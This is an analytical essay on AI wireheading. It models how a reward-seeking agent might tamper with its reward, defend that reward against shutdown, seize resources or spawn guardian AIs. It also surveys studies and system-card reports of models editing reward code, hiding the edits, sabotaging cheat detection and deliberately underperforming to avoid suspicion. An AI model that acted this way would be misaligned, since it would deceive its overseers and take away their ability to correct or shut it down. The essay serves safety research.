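This is plausible where developers guard their rewards poorly, but not every trick is wireheading. The easiest way to get more reward will often be to exploit a flaw in the measure, such as a test that accepts wrong answers. An AI that does this still has a reason to improve, as with the robot rewarded for bleach. Early reward hacking is therefore poor evidence that wireheading will also come early.

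There is little evidence about whether AI systems will be able to tamper before they can improve AI. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that reinforcement learning agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, and expected tampering to become more common as agents improved. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* also suggests that the problem may intensify as models scale, and notes that leading models are getting better at telling when someone is evaluating them. These are reasons to expect the ability to tamper to grow with capability, but they don't show that it will come first.

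An AI may well learn to tamper with its reward at about the same time as it learns to improve itself, because writing code, finding bugs and understanding how a training system works would help with both. For wireheading to act as a safety valve, the AI would have to learn to tamper before it could speed up AI research, which could happen when it was only about as good as a human researcher. That is earlier than the safety valve's defenders sometimes suggest. An AI that learned to tamper after that point, even if it was not yet superintelligent, would already be in a cycle of self-improvement.

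The defenders also worry that securing rewards removes a check on AI self-improvement. The model comparing tampering with self-improvement partly supports this worry. In it, if a guard delays the agent by more than 55 steps, an agent that would have tampered improves itself instead. Leaving the signal unguarded would preserve this check only for AIs that seek reward and can find the signal.

A design that removes the incentive to tamper would, like a guard, remove the brake on self-improvement, but the agent would want capability for a different reason. A guarded reward-seeker has a reason to become more capable so that it can defeat the guard. An agent that judges every plan by its current reward function, and has no incentive to feed that function misleading inputs, would want more capability only to do better at what the function rewards. That could still be dangerous if the function were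 wrong.

### Chances that add up over many rounds

Even an AI that prefers improvement might end up tampering while improving itself. When an AI rewrites its source code, it has to test the new version, stop the old one and start the new one. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that this process can go wrong, and that the risk of the AI hacking its own reward function accumulates with each stage of self-improvement. They also expect bugs to become more likely the more often an AI rewrites itself.

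Suppose the AI has a 5% chance of starting to tamper in each round. The chance that it has done so within n rounds is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 40% after 10 rounds and 92% after 50. Given enough rounds, it will almost certainly tamper.

But this conclusion assumes the chance stays the same. If the AI got better at checking its own changes, so that the chance halved after every round, the total would stay below 10% no matter how many rounds followed. The chance might instead rise, because a more capable AI finds more ways to tamper. Turchin and Denkenberger don't estimate how it would change. They compare the AI to a drug addict and cite Eurisko, which was far simpler than the AIs in question.

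The accumulating risk of tampering also supports a weaker conclusion than the sceptics want. If the chance of tampering is a constant 5% per round, the AI is more likely than not to get through thirteen rounds without tampering, and that might be enough for it to surpass human intelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves treat an advanced AI halting mostly as a danger to people who have come to depend on it, and they consider such a halt unlikely at late stages.

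### Who does the improving

The cost model describes one agent choosing between upgrading itself and tampering. A developer might instead direct many copies of an AI to do research on the next model, as developers already do to some extent. A copy that writes training code might get its reward when a grader scores the code. The next model arrives after the copy's task has ended, so the improvement brings the copy no reward, however easy it is. The copy still does the research if good research earns the best grade.

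Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained to maximize only its immediate reward has no incentive to influence any later state or reward. An overseer can still guide it through a long project by rewarding it with approval for each step that looks useful for later steps, and the agent needn't care how the project turns out.

When developers run the loop, the relevant comparison is between tampering and doing the current task well. Cheating could then slow progress by making the research worse. In another of their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model write tests for a program and then the program itself. They rewarded it for writing correct tests, however little they covered, and for the share of those tests that its program passed. The model learned to write trivial tests and earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on separate, more thorough tests.

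The researchers had prompted the model to program badly at first so that training had room to improve it, which makes the setting somewhat artificial. A developer who relied on such programs might still be slowed down, but because the work was unreliable, not because the model had run out of reward to seek. Training the model to look only one step ahead prevented this trick and produced better programs. Farquhar and colleagues say this method doesn't stop a model from cheating in a single step, for example by writing a program that recognizes the expected tests and returns the listed answers. They say it may also rule out good strategies that no human overseer would understand.

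Developers could also make tampering less attractive by giving a reward-seeking AI the reward it wants. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that they consider this, as long as the AI isn't caught behaving dangerously and remains useful. In the cost model, an agent that already receives 1 at every step has a total of 100, and spending five steps on tampering would reduce this to 95.1. But a reward-seeker that gets reward regardless of the quality of its work has no reason to do good research. Developers would have to rely on another motive or make some of the reward depend on results, which would bring back some of the incentive to tamper.

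A developer whose AI wireheads can discard it and train another, and other developers may be close behind. Turchin and Denkenberger guess that about a hundred teams will reach human-level AI within two years of one another, or about seven days apart on average. This spacing is speculative, but if it were even roughly right, one AI's decision to tamper would barely delay the others.

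## What an agent does after it has seized its reward

Suppose a reward-seeking AI tampers with its reward signal and nobody discards the AI straight away. It tampered to increase its total reward over many steps, and that total still depends on how long the signal stays at its maximum. The fourth premise of the wireheading argument, that more capability would add nothing once the signal is at its maximum, does not account for this.

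### An agent whose only aim is to survive

In the second half of their paper on the delusion box, Ring and Orseau let the environment overwrite the agent's own program. Each of the agent's actions includes the code it proposes to run next, and the environment returns the code that will actually run, which may be different. The agent is therefore mortal, meaning that the environment may replace its program with one that no longer pursues its aims.

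For comparison, they define a survival agent. It scores 1 at every step on which its code is still the original code and 0 on every other step, and it has no other aim. They argue that a reinforcement learner with a delusion box acts exactly like this survival agent under three conditions:

- The learner's program can only be the original or a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box show a reward of 0.
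- Faking the reward hides nothing. The agent sees the false reward, but it also receives everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward.
- The agent already knows how its environment works and plans perfectly.

While the learner's original program is running, it sets the box to show a reward of 1. If the simpleton has taken over, the reward is 0. The learner therefore gets a reward of 1 on exactly the steps when its original program survives, which are also the steps when the survival agent scores 1. Both agents look equally far ahead, so the same plan is best for both.

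Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way as in this special case, and they conclude that real reinforcement learners with access to a delusion box could "behave precisely like survival agents".

That conclusion contradicts the sceptics' picture of an idle machine, but on its own it doesn't show that the machine would improve itself. A survival agent scores 0 if its code changes at all, even for the better, so it would refuse every upgrade. The reinforcement learner behaves the same way only because the simpleton is the only alternative. If there were a third program, an improved version that also keeps the box at 1, the survival agent would still refuse to become it. The reinforcement learner would get full reward from either version, and would have a reason to switch if the improved one were better at avoiding replacement by the simpleton.

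Trying to survive can also make an agent timid. Ring and Orseau describe an environment in which one action is harmless and another deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the survival agent considers this environment likely enough, it never tries the second action again. If that action later became harmless, the agent would never find out. A wireheaded AI might likewise stop learning about anything that seemed dangerous to investigate, which would partly stall its self-improvement. But Ring and Orseau also point out that a survival agent benefits from safe exploration, because understanding its environment better helps it plan how to avoid danger.

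Using the box blinds Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents to threats, so they face a conflict that the reinforcement learner doesn't. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeker might first make itself safe, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. The prediction-seeker needs information to stay alive, but any information that surprises it counts as a prediction error. Either agent might blind itself and become easy to switch off.

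### What it is worth to make the reward last

Critics of the "safety valve" idea point out that operators could still shut down an AI that has seized its reward, or restore its old reward function, so the AI has a reason to stop them. In the extreme case, its surest protection would be a world with no other independent agents.

A small model shows how strong the motive is. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step while its setting lasts, and let p be the probability that the setting survives from one step to the next. If the setting fails, the agent receives nothing from then on. With a discount factor of γ, the agent's expected total is

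1 + γp + (γp)² + … = 1/(1 − γp)

Danger and impatience have the same effect in this formula. A 10% chance per step of losing everything reduces the value of the future as much as a discount factor of 0.9 would.

Suppose the agent could raise p from 0.9 to 0.999 by spending some steps on its defences. During those steps it would get no reward, and p would stay at 0.9. The last column of the table shows the largest number of steps it would be willing to spend.

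| Discount factor | Value at p = 0.9 | Value at p = 0.999 | Value with no risk | Steps worth spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 | 19 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 | 36 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the better defences raise the value of the agent's future from 9.2 to 91. If building them takes ten steps without reward, the plan is worth 0.891^10 × 91, or 28.7, about three times as much as doing nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, the defences add only about 0.2, and ten steps without reward would leave the agent with almost nothing. Whether the fourth premise holds therefore depends on how heavily the agent discounts future reward.

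The assumption that defence reduces reward also favours the sceptics. A robot whose counter always reads 100 loses no points by fitting a lock to the door. If defence doesn't reduce reward, even the agent with a discount factor of 0.5 prefers to defend, because its discounted reward is 2.0 if it does and 1.8 if it doesn't. Only an agent that gives no weight to later steps would be indifferent.

The more likely drawback is risk, since an attempt to copy itself or lock people out might alert the owner. Suppose an attempt either raises p from 0.9 to 0.999 at once or fails and leaves the agent with no further reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 10%, so a far-sighted wirehead with an insecure reward would take a gamble that fails almost 90% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.5, the chance of success has to be above 91%.

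Strong defences would benefit the agent half as much as before if the owner responded to tampering only by repairing the counter and putting the agent back to work for a reward of 0.5 per step. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would then expect a total discounted reward of 54.6 with the weak defences and 95.5 with the strong ones. The benefit would be smaller because the agent would lose less if its defences failed.

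### Whether security requires more capability

An agent that wants to protect its reward doesn't necessarily have a motive for an intelligence explosion. One padlock might be enough to raise p from 0.9 to 0.999. After that, the agent needs more capability only if the remaining threats are serious and it can't deal with them with its current abilities.

An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would also gain less from each further improvement. Cutting the risk to a tenth again, from 0.001 to 0.0001 per step, raises the value of its future from 91 to 99. Another tenfold cut adds less than 1. Suppose each cut required the agent to rewrite its planner, and a failed rewrite would destroy the agent. The first rewrite would need about a 92% chance of success to be worthwhile, and the second would need more than 99%. Eventually, the next rewrite would be more dangerous than the threats it was meant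 to address, and the agent would stop improving itself.

The agent does stall, but this happens once its reward is secure rather than when it first tampers with it. More patient agents stall later. Suppose the cleaning robot counts all of its 10,000 remaining steps equally and receives 1 for each step on which its setting survives. If the risk of losing the setting is 0.001 per step, the robot expects a total of about 1,000. At 0.0001 it expects about 6,300, and at 0.00001 about 9,500. Cutting the risk from 0.001 to 0.0001 multiplies this robot's total by about six, but adds only 9% for the agent with a discount factor of 0.99.

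The threats may also change. Owners can improve their monitoring, and other developers can build stronger AIs. If a wirehead kept its abilities fixed, p might fall over time, and the agent would then have to improve to keep its reward as safe as before. With few rivals, it could stop improving much sooner. We can't tell from the model which is more likely, because it assumes that only the agent changes p.

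### Ten paperclips and a counter at its maximum

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses a different argument to reach the idea of an agent that is never quite finished. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary written for a reading group on the book, describes wireheading as one form of "perverse instantiation", in which an AI satisfies its goal in a way its programmers did not foresee. It also describes "infrastructure profusion". *Malignant AI failure mode*, an encyclopedia entry, defines this as turning large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal, ruining humanity's prospects.

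Even a goal that sounds modest can lead to infrastructure profusion. Suppose an AI wants exactly ten paperclips and appears to have made them. It might have miscounted, so it gains a little by counting again, and a little more by building a better instrument to count with. Becoming more certain is always worth more to it than stopping. Similarly, a wireheaded AI whose reward is 1 now can always become a little surer that its reward will still be 1 tomorrow.

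The reasoning requires an agent that acts on any gain, however small. One participant in the reading group objected that people don't optimize this way, but look for an answer that is good enough and move on to the next problem. Another suggested letting the AI stop once it was, for example, 89 to 95% certain. A wirehead with such a rule might sit idle with mediocre defences. But this keeps the fourth premise by changing the first, which says that the system maximizes its reward signal. A sceptic who relies on "good enough" also has to explain why the AI would tamper when its honest reward was already acceptable.

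A third participant said that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimizing. Such a refusal would limit a wirehead as long as someone else controlled its power supply, but it would also give the wirehead a reason to acquire its own.

A wirehead could resist its owner without any taste for domination. It needs only to prefer more reward to less and to see that the owner might take the reward away. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, objects that such scenarios project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, since being smart is not the same as wanting something. He is right that intelligence doesn't supply the goal, but a wirehead already wants reward. *Instrumental Divergence*, by Gallow, uses decision theory to examine what rational agents with randomly selected desires would do, and finds that they are biased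 towards choices that leave less up to chance and towards preserving their desires. The first bias fits the wirehead well, but it isn't a guarantee, and it doesn't show how much an agent would sacrifice for greater certainty.

Bostrom's scenarios also assume that the AI has the means to act. According to an article on his argument from the technology ethics institute IEET, the disasters come from a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, and Bostrom expects there could be many harmless failures too. A wirehead no cleverer than its owners might want to stop them from interfering with its reward but be unable to. An agent that can't yet protect its reward also has more reason to improve itself so that it can.

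### An argument from six assumptions

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* sets out the conditions for a disaster more explicitly. Their agent plans over the long term in a world it has to learn about, and they make six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent can think up explanations of how its environment works at least as well as a person can.
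2. When it is uncertain, it understands the costs and benefits of learning more and acts on them rationally.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias against the explanation that the physical reward signal is what counts.
4. It can cheaply test this explanation against the one its designers intended.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why an achievement is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
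6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat an imperfect opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to interfere with how it gets its reward, and the other two concern what happens when people try to stop it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the expected result, in which the agent outcompetes people for resources such as energy and leaves them too little to grow food. The agent would use the energy to make ever more certain that nothing interrupted its reward, not to make the reward larger.

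Some of these assumptions fail for particular designs. An agent that has only ever seen chess positions can explain its rewards with the simple rule that winning games brings reward. An explanation that also included a computer, a room and a memory cell would be far longer, so the agent might have a strong bias against it. This is less reassuring for an AI that works in the physical world and already has a model of computers. An agent that cares only about the next few steps might never run the test in the fourth assumption, because a single experiment would use up most of the time it cares about. And if designers sealed an agent and its operator in a room until the end of an episode, they might be able to give a theoretical reason why the agent could not interfere, as BoMAI's designers hope to.

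*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* discusses several such ways out and raises concerns about each. Besides short-sightedness and risk aversion, they include training an agent to imitate people, having it infer people's goals from their behaviour, and "quantilization", in which the agent picks at random from the better actions a person might plausibly take, rather than searching for the best action.

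The most common criticism comes from researchers who share Turner's view that training with reward need not produce an agent that wants reward. They say an agent may well hypothesize that the signal is what counts and still not act on it. For example, a monk may understand that a drug would feel more rewarding than any meditation, and refuse it because it would draw him away from what he values now.

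Defenders of the argument reply with an example involving video games. Suppose developers repeatedly give an agent games it has never seen and let it play each one fifty times. To do well, the agent has to treat reward as evidence of success, work out what produces it, and do that. In practice, this amounts to deliberately maximizing reward. The critics answer that the agent might do so only because it enjoys games or likes to compete. The defenders think its deeper reasons make no difference to what it will do, just as one can predict that a fugitive who walks into the White House will be arrested, whatever his reason for going.

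But the deeper reason for pursuing reward does matter once the agent can tamper with the reward. A player who wants a high score because it reflects skill has no use for a counter stuck at the maximum, and no reason to guard it. The video game shows that a capable agent must be able to pursue reward deliberately, but not that it would keep doing so when reward no longer reflected success. This dispute is about the sceptics' first premise. If the critics are right about a given AI, it will neither wirehead nor defend a wireheaded reward.

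The six assumptions are also not enough to support the conclusion about energy, because taking everything from everyone is risky. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 has already reached p = 0.999. Its future is worth 91, and perfect security would be worth 100, so it should accept at most a 9% chance of losing everything in a fight for complete control. If it has reached p = 0.9999, it should accept at most about 1%. The sixth assumption supports the conclusion only if the agent is so much stronger than people that the fight carries almost no risk. An agent with a precarious reward would accept much worse odds.

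### Believing itself safe

Sceptics reply that an AI that can edit its reward can also edit its expectations. Changing one line of code so that the AI predicts a 100% chance of survival would be much easier than taking over the world. They expect an AI that cheats on its reward to change this prediction too, and then it would have no reason to build defences.

The reply is that the AI has to decide on the edit using the expectations it has now. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step, has a discount factor of 0.99, and has a 0.9 chance of surviving each step. After an edit that made it believe it was safe, it would expect a total discounted reward of 100. Before the edit, however, it can foresee that this belief won't keep the owner out of the room, so the edit leaves the value of its future at 9.2. If the false belief would make it careless and lower its chance of survival to 0.8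 per step, the value would be only 4.8. Building real defences could add up to 91, so the agent builds them.

This reasoning doesn't also protect the reward, because the agent is trying to increase the reward signal, whereas it uses its forecasts only to choose actions. Rewriting its counter increases the signal, but if it rewrites its forecasts, it gets the same signal as before and becomes worse at predicting it.

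An agent would want to make the edit if it rated each plan by how good its future would look to it afterwards. In Everitt and colleagues' terms for self-modifying agents, it would be hedonistic about its beliefs. An ignorant agent would be indifferent to the edit and might make it by accident. So the sceptics' answer works for some badly designed agents, but it doesn't follow from seeking reward.

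### Losing the ability to plan

An AI might also wreck its own planning while tampering with its reward. Suppose a robot doesn't realize that it is part of the world it observes. It notices that its reward is high whenever a certain program outputs a large number, but it doesn't recognize the program as its own planner. It rewrites the program to always output the largest possible number, so the planner now gives every plan the same top rating. The robot then has no reason to prefer one action to another and stops doing anything useful, like the "bricked" machine that sceptics describe.

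This scenario depends on the robot being clever enough to find and rewrite the program but not clever enough to recognize it as its own planner. A robot that recognized it would predict that the rewrite would leave it unable to guard its reward. It might still go ahead if the reward would be just as safe without that ability, but in most cases a working planner helps to secure future reward.

The robot could also create a second AI first. Suppose the robot's aim is to keep as much current as possible flowing through a particular wire. If it can program other computers, it could give the second AI the sole aim of protecting that wire and supplying it with power. If the robot then burned out its own circuits, the second AI would go on guarding the wire, and might have to make itself very capable to do so. Self-improvement would then continue even though the robot itself had stalled.

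Everitt and colleagues warn that a hedonistic agent that has replaced its utility function with "return 1" could, in the worst case, care only about surviving to enjoy its false rewards. They compare it to a computer virus, a very simple survival agent that can already be hard to stop. In more benign cases, the agent wouldn't care whether anyone shut it down. They don't settle which conditions lead to each outcome.

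An agent that changes its utility function to "return 1" may become indifferent to being switched off, as the sceptics predict, depending on how it scores the steps after shutdown. If those steps also score 1, the agent loses nothing by being off. If scoring stops at shutdown, each extra step of operation adds to the total, so the agent has a reason to survive. An agent that changes only its reward signal still aims to get future reward, so it usually has a reason to stay on.

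### Agents that don't look ahead

Sceptics can most reliably save the fourth premise by assuming that the agent is short-sighted. *Superintelligence 12* concedes that short time horizons and goals that take little to satisfy should make long-term investments in infrastructure or greater intelligence less valuable. An extremely short-sighted agent that liked current in a wire might even send a burst of high voltage through itself now rather than arrange a steady supply for later.

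A short-sighted agent won't improve itself, whether or not it can tamper with its reward. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would not spend ten steps without reward on any upgrade, even if its reward function were perfectly secure. If this agent wireheads and then does nothing, the tampering has not prevented an intelligence explosion, because the agent would not have started one for the sake of its own future reward. Wireheading stops an agent from improving itself only if the agent looks far enough ahead to want to improve itself but not far enough to want to protect its reward.

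Such a gap could arise if an agent faced a weak threat that it could do little about, because protection would then be worth less to it than an ordinary upgrade had been before it tampered. But protection and upgrades both generally require giving something up now for more reward later, so an agent patient enough for one will often be patient enough for the other. Developers also have commercial reasons to build AIs that can carry out long projects, although an AI can work on a long project without caring about reward beyond its current step, as with the approval-trained agents in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments.

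### Counters with no maximum

All these calculations assume that the reward at each step can't exceed some fixed value. Many things that developers might reward have no obvious maximum. *Existential risks from AI?* (2024), a blog post, quotes an article in *Science* by Cohen and others that gives the example of an agent trained to maximize profit on an online retail platform, with money as its reward. An agent that took control of the number recording its profit could always make that number larger.

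Turchin and Denkenberger say that an AI that hacks its reward function will either stop all external activity or "create bigger and bigger memory blocks" to hold a larger reward. Each extra bit of memory roughly doubles the largest number a counter can hold, from 127 with 7 bits to 255 with 8. Going from 64 bits to 128 raises it from about 10^19 to about 10^38. An AI that keeps adding memory could endanger the world around it, because memory takes material and power.

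The fourth premise is false for this agent because its reward signal has no maximum. More capability could always bring more memory and therefore more reward. The agent would also accept very large risks. If adding one bit of memory would permanently double its reward, it should try even with an almost 50% chance of destroying everything it had.

Whether an agent behaves this way depends on how it reads its reward. If its planner reads only 8 bits of the counter, a longer counter looks no better than an 8-bit one. The agent could expand its planner to read more bits, but it would judge that change with its current planner, which would still read the reward as 255, so it would see no benefit. This limit puts the agent back in the bounded case, where it can increase its total reward only by keeping the reward at its maximum for longer.

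An infinite reward would instead leave the agent with no reason to improve or protect itself, as Menezes predicts. The usual computer format for decimal numbers includes a symbol for infinity, and Menezes's puzzle program gave itself a score of infinity for any arrangement of the tiles. In ordinary arithmetic, infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. An agent that received such a reward once would have an infinite total however long it survived, so better defences would add nothing. A developer could prevent this by making the program reject infinite values. The agent's highest possible reward would then be the largest finite number, and it would have a reason to keep it.

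## What experiments and deployed systems show

Existing systems can provide evidence on whether AI systems tamper when they can, and whether tampering stops them from becoming more capable. An early case is Eurisko, Lenat's program for making discoveries. It spent some nights doing nothing, and it also produced a rule that took credit for other rules' work.

Eurisko stored its ideas as concepts with labelled slots. One slot held the concept's "worth", a number up to 1,000, and another named its creator, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*. At first every creator slot named Lenat, but as the program ran, more of them named the rule that had produced the concept. A rule gained worth by helping to produce valuable concepts.

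One of the first rules Eurisko invented soon reached a worth of 999. Lenat's team investigated and found that the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat's *Nature of Heuristics III* (1983) describes such tricks as hard to prevent, because Eurisko's rules could change the program's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rules could not modify it.

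The rule tampered with the record that determined its worth, but it had no goal of raising that worth. Eurisko made new rules by changing old ones and favoured those with high worth, so a rule that happened to take credit would do well without any foresight. Eurisko as a whole didn't stall either. With its help, Lenat won the American championship of *Traveller*, a game of space battles, in 1981 and 1982. Menezes would expect a superintelligence to get past a protected core like Lenat's, but Eurisko was much too simple to test that.

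### Models that set their own grades

The closest thing to a delusion box for language models is the experiment in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* It used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

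- **Control:** the reward was an outside score for the model's answer.
- **Honest:** the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the outside score.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade was the reward.

The study first proves that a reward maximizer in the selfgrade condition should always give itself full marks. If honest work earns at most 0.8 per step and the model can award itself 1 at any time, it gives up at least 0.2 on each step it grades honestly. The discount factor makes no difference, because tampering takes no time, carries no risk and is always available. The proof therefore does not cover slow or dangerous tampering, which is where the third premise of the wireheading argument is weakest.

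The models did roughly what the proof predicts. When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95, while the outside score for the summaries was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. On average, the models' own grades exceeded the outside scores by about 0.92 for summaries and about 0.20 for film reviews.

Much of the inflation on summaries also appeared in the honest condition, where grades didn't affect reward. The models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 in that condition, and control over the reward added only about 0.37. The outside score can also be too low for a good summary that uses different words from the reference summary, because it measures how many words the two share. The smaller inflation on film reviews is easier to attribute to the reward, since the models didn't overrate themselves on that task in the honest condition.

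This experiment is also the best direct evidence that tampering can stop a system from getting better at its task. Llama mostly stopped doing the tasks once it controlled its own reward, while Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right as it inflated its grades. But neither model gave up an opportunity to improve, because better answers earned no extra reward in the selfgrade condition and training therefore could not favour them. When an outside score set the reward, reward tracked accuracy.

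The study calls the behaviour wireheading, and the models did set their reward directly. However, the researchers had given them control of it, so they didn't have to find a way to tamper with it or bypass a safeguard. Generous grading also doesn't show that the models wanted reward.

### From flattery to editing the reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model that had learned minor forms of cheating would go on to change its own reward function. They trained the model on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. In an early task, the model could get a high reward by flattering a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete.

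The researchers then placed the model in a setting it had not trained in, where it could edit the code that supposedly computed its reward. It edited that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in seven of the 45 it also tried to hide the change. A model with no training in cheating never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. When the researchers trained the first model to stop the milder cheating, it tampered with its reward less often but still did it sometimes.

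This was reward tampering, and nobody had rewarded the model for that particular act. It is weaker evidence that the model wanted reward. The researchers had just rewarded it for cheating over several rounds of training, and it may have carried over a general habit of cheating. The edits were also very rare, and one would expect a capable agent that always chooses the action with the highest reward to make them more often.

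MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used more realistic tasks in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real Anthropic training tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat. Some of its methods exploited weak tests, and another tampered with the testing program by changing how it reported results.

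A cheat that always passes a task can stop a model from learning anything more from it, because a real solution earns no more reward than the cheat. This resembles the stall sceptics predict, but it affects one task at a time, and a developer who notices can repair or remove the task.

The model also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried in 12% of trials to sabotage the project's ability to detect cheating. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated almost every time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. This drop is hard to explain if training simply made the model seek reward, because permission to cheat didn't change which actions earned reward. The model seems to have learned something broader, perhaps that it was the kind of AI that breaks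 rules.

### Whether training makes a model follow its grader

These experiments show more about what models do than why they do it. A model that aims for reward from its grader, the program that scores its work in training, behaves just like one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two motives by changing what models believed about the grader.

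The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, generated two sets of fictional memos, news articles and papers, thousands of documents in all. In one set, the grader rewards a certain behaviour and the company's leaders prefer the opposite. The other set swaps these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and compared how the copies behaved. If each copy does what the grader rewards in its documents, the model is following the grader's preferences over the leaders'.

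The documents need to describe both sides, because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that its users and developers shared it. The researchers changed beliefs through training rather than stating the grader's preference in the prompt because capable models sometimes recognize such a statement as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between grader and users as a test and sided with the users.

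The main results come from versions of o3 that OpenAI saved during a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
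|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same trend appeared, less consistently, in 14 coding tests of trivial style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. In a separate comparison, a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

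This is good evidence for part of the sceptics' first premise. More training made a model focus more on what the grader would reward, though Turner is right that training with reward need not produce a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as developers train models for longer and the models learn more about their situation. It is less clear how far the tendency carries over to released models, because developers normally add safety training before release.

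The study also defines reward-seeking too broadly for the wireheading argument. Its definition covers any model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards, including one that pleases the grader only to avoid being retrained, so that it can pursue some other goal later. Højmark and colleagues call such a model an "instrumental" reward-seeker, and one that values reward for its own sake a "terminal" reward-seeker. The test doesn't distinguish between the two, but an instrumental reward-seeker whose reward was secure at its maximum would still have its other goal to pursue, and more capability could help with that.

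The promise test also gave the model no way to change its score directly. A model that writes what its grader rewards might not tamper with its score even if it could. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, some versions of o3 looked for the grader's code and read it in up to a third of trials, but reading the code doesn't show that they would change it.

### What developers report about recent models

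Developers describe similar behaviour in system cards, the reports they publish about a model's testing. Højmark and colleagues summarise several from 2026. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Giving up some of its score to reduce the risk of being caught would also help an agent conceal tampering.

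In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness that it was being graded, even when neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished tasks that were easy to cheat on from those that weren't. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, it earned less reward in training. This result supports Turner's critics, since thinking about the grader evidently helped the model earn reward.

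The independent evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found the highest rate of cheating it had detected in any public model with the same test setup. The model used its interim submissions to learn about hidden tests. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's model tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. It didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to.

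Such reports may miss some cheating. For example, if developers penalized a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, it might stop mentioning them but keep taking them. Developers who relied on that reasoning could then conclude that the model was cheating less.

The findings differ in how much they help the sceptics:

| Finding | Exploited a flawed measure | Altered the measure | Sought reward as an end |
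|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko's credit-taking rule | No | Yes | No |
| Models that graded themselves | No | Yes, by design of the experiment | Not shown |
| Denison and colleagues' model | Yes, in training | Yes, in 45 of 32,768 trials | Not shown |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues' model | Yes | Yes, with one of its methods | Not shown |
| Late version of o3 in the promise test | Not tested | Not tested | Possibly |
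| Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Not in the cases described | Not shown |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Tried to, rarely | Not reported | Not shown |

The wireheading argument assumes a system that seeks reward as an end, and predicts that such a system will alter the measure of reward when it can. Of the relevant behaviours, exploiting a flawed measure is by far the most common in deployed models, but it gives the argument little support, because a model can often exploit the flaw further by becoming more capable. No finding clearly shows a model that both tampers with the measure and wants reward for its own sake. Sceptics can fairly reply that developers rarely give a model access to the code that computes its reward, so the absence of such cases is weak evidence that models wouldn't tamper.

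### Capability has kept rising

The models' abilities grew quickly over the same period. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

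The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast if other developers' models are included. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times its old level without AI.

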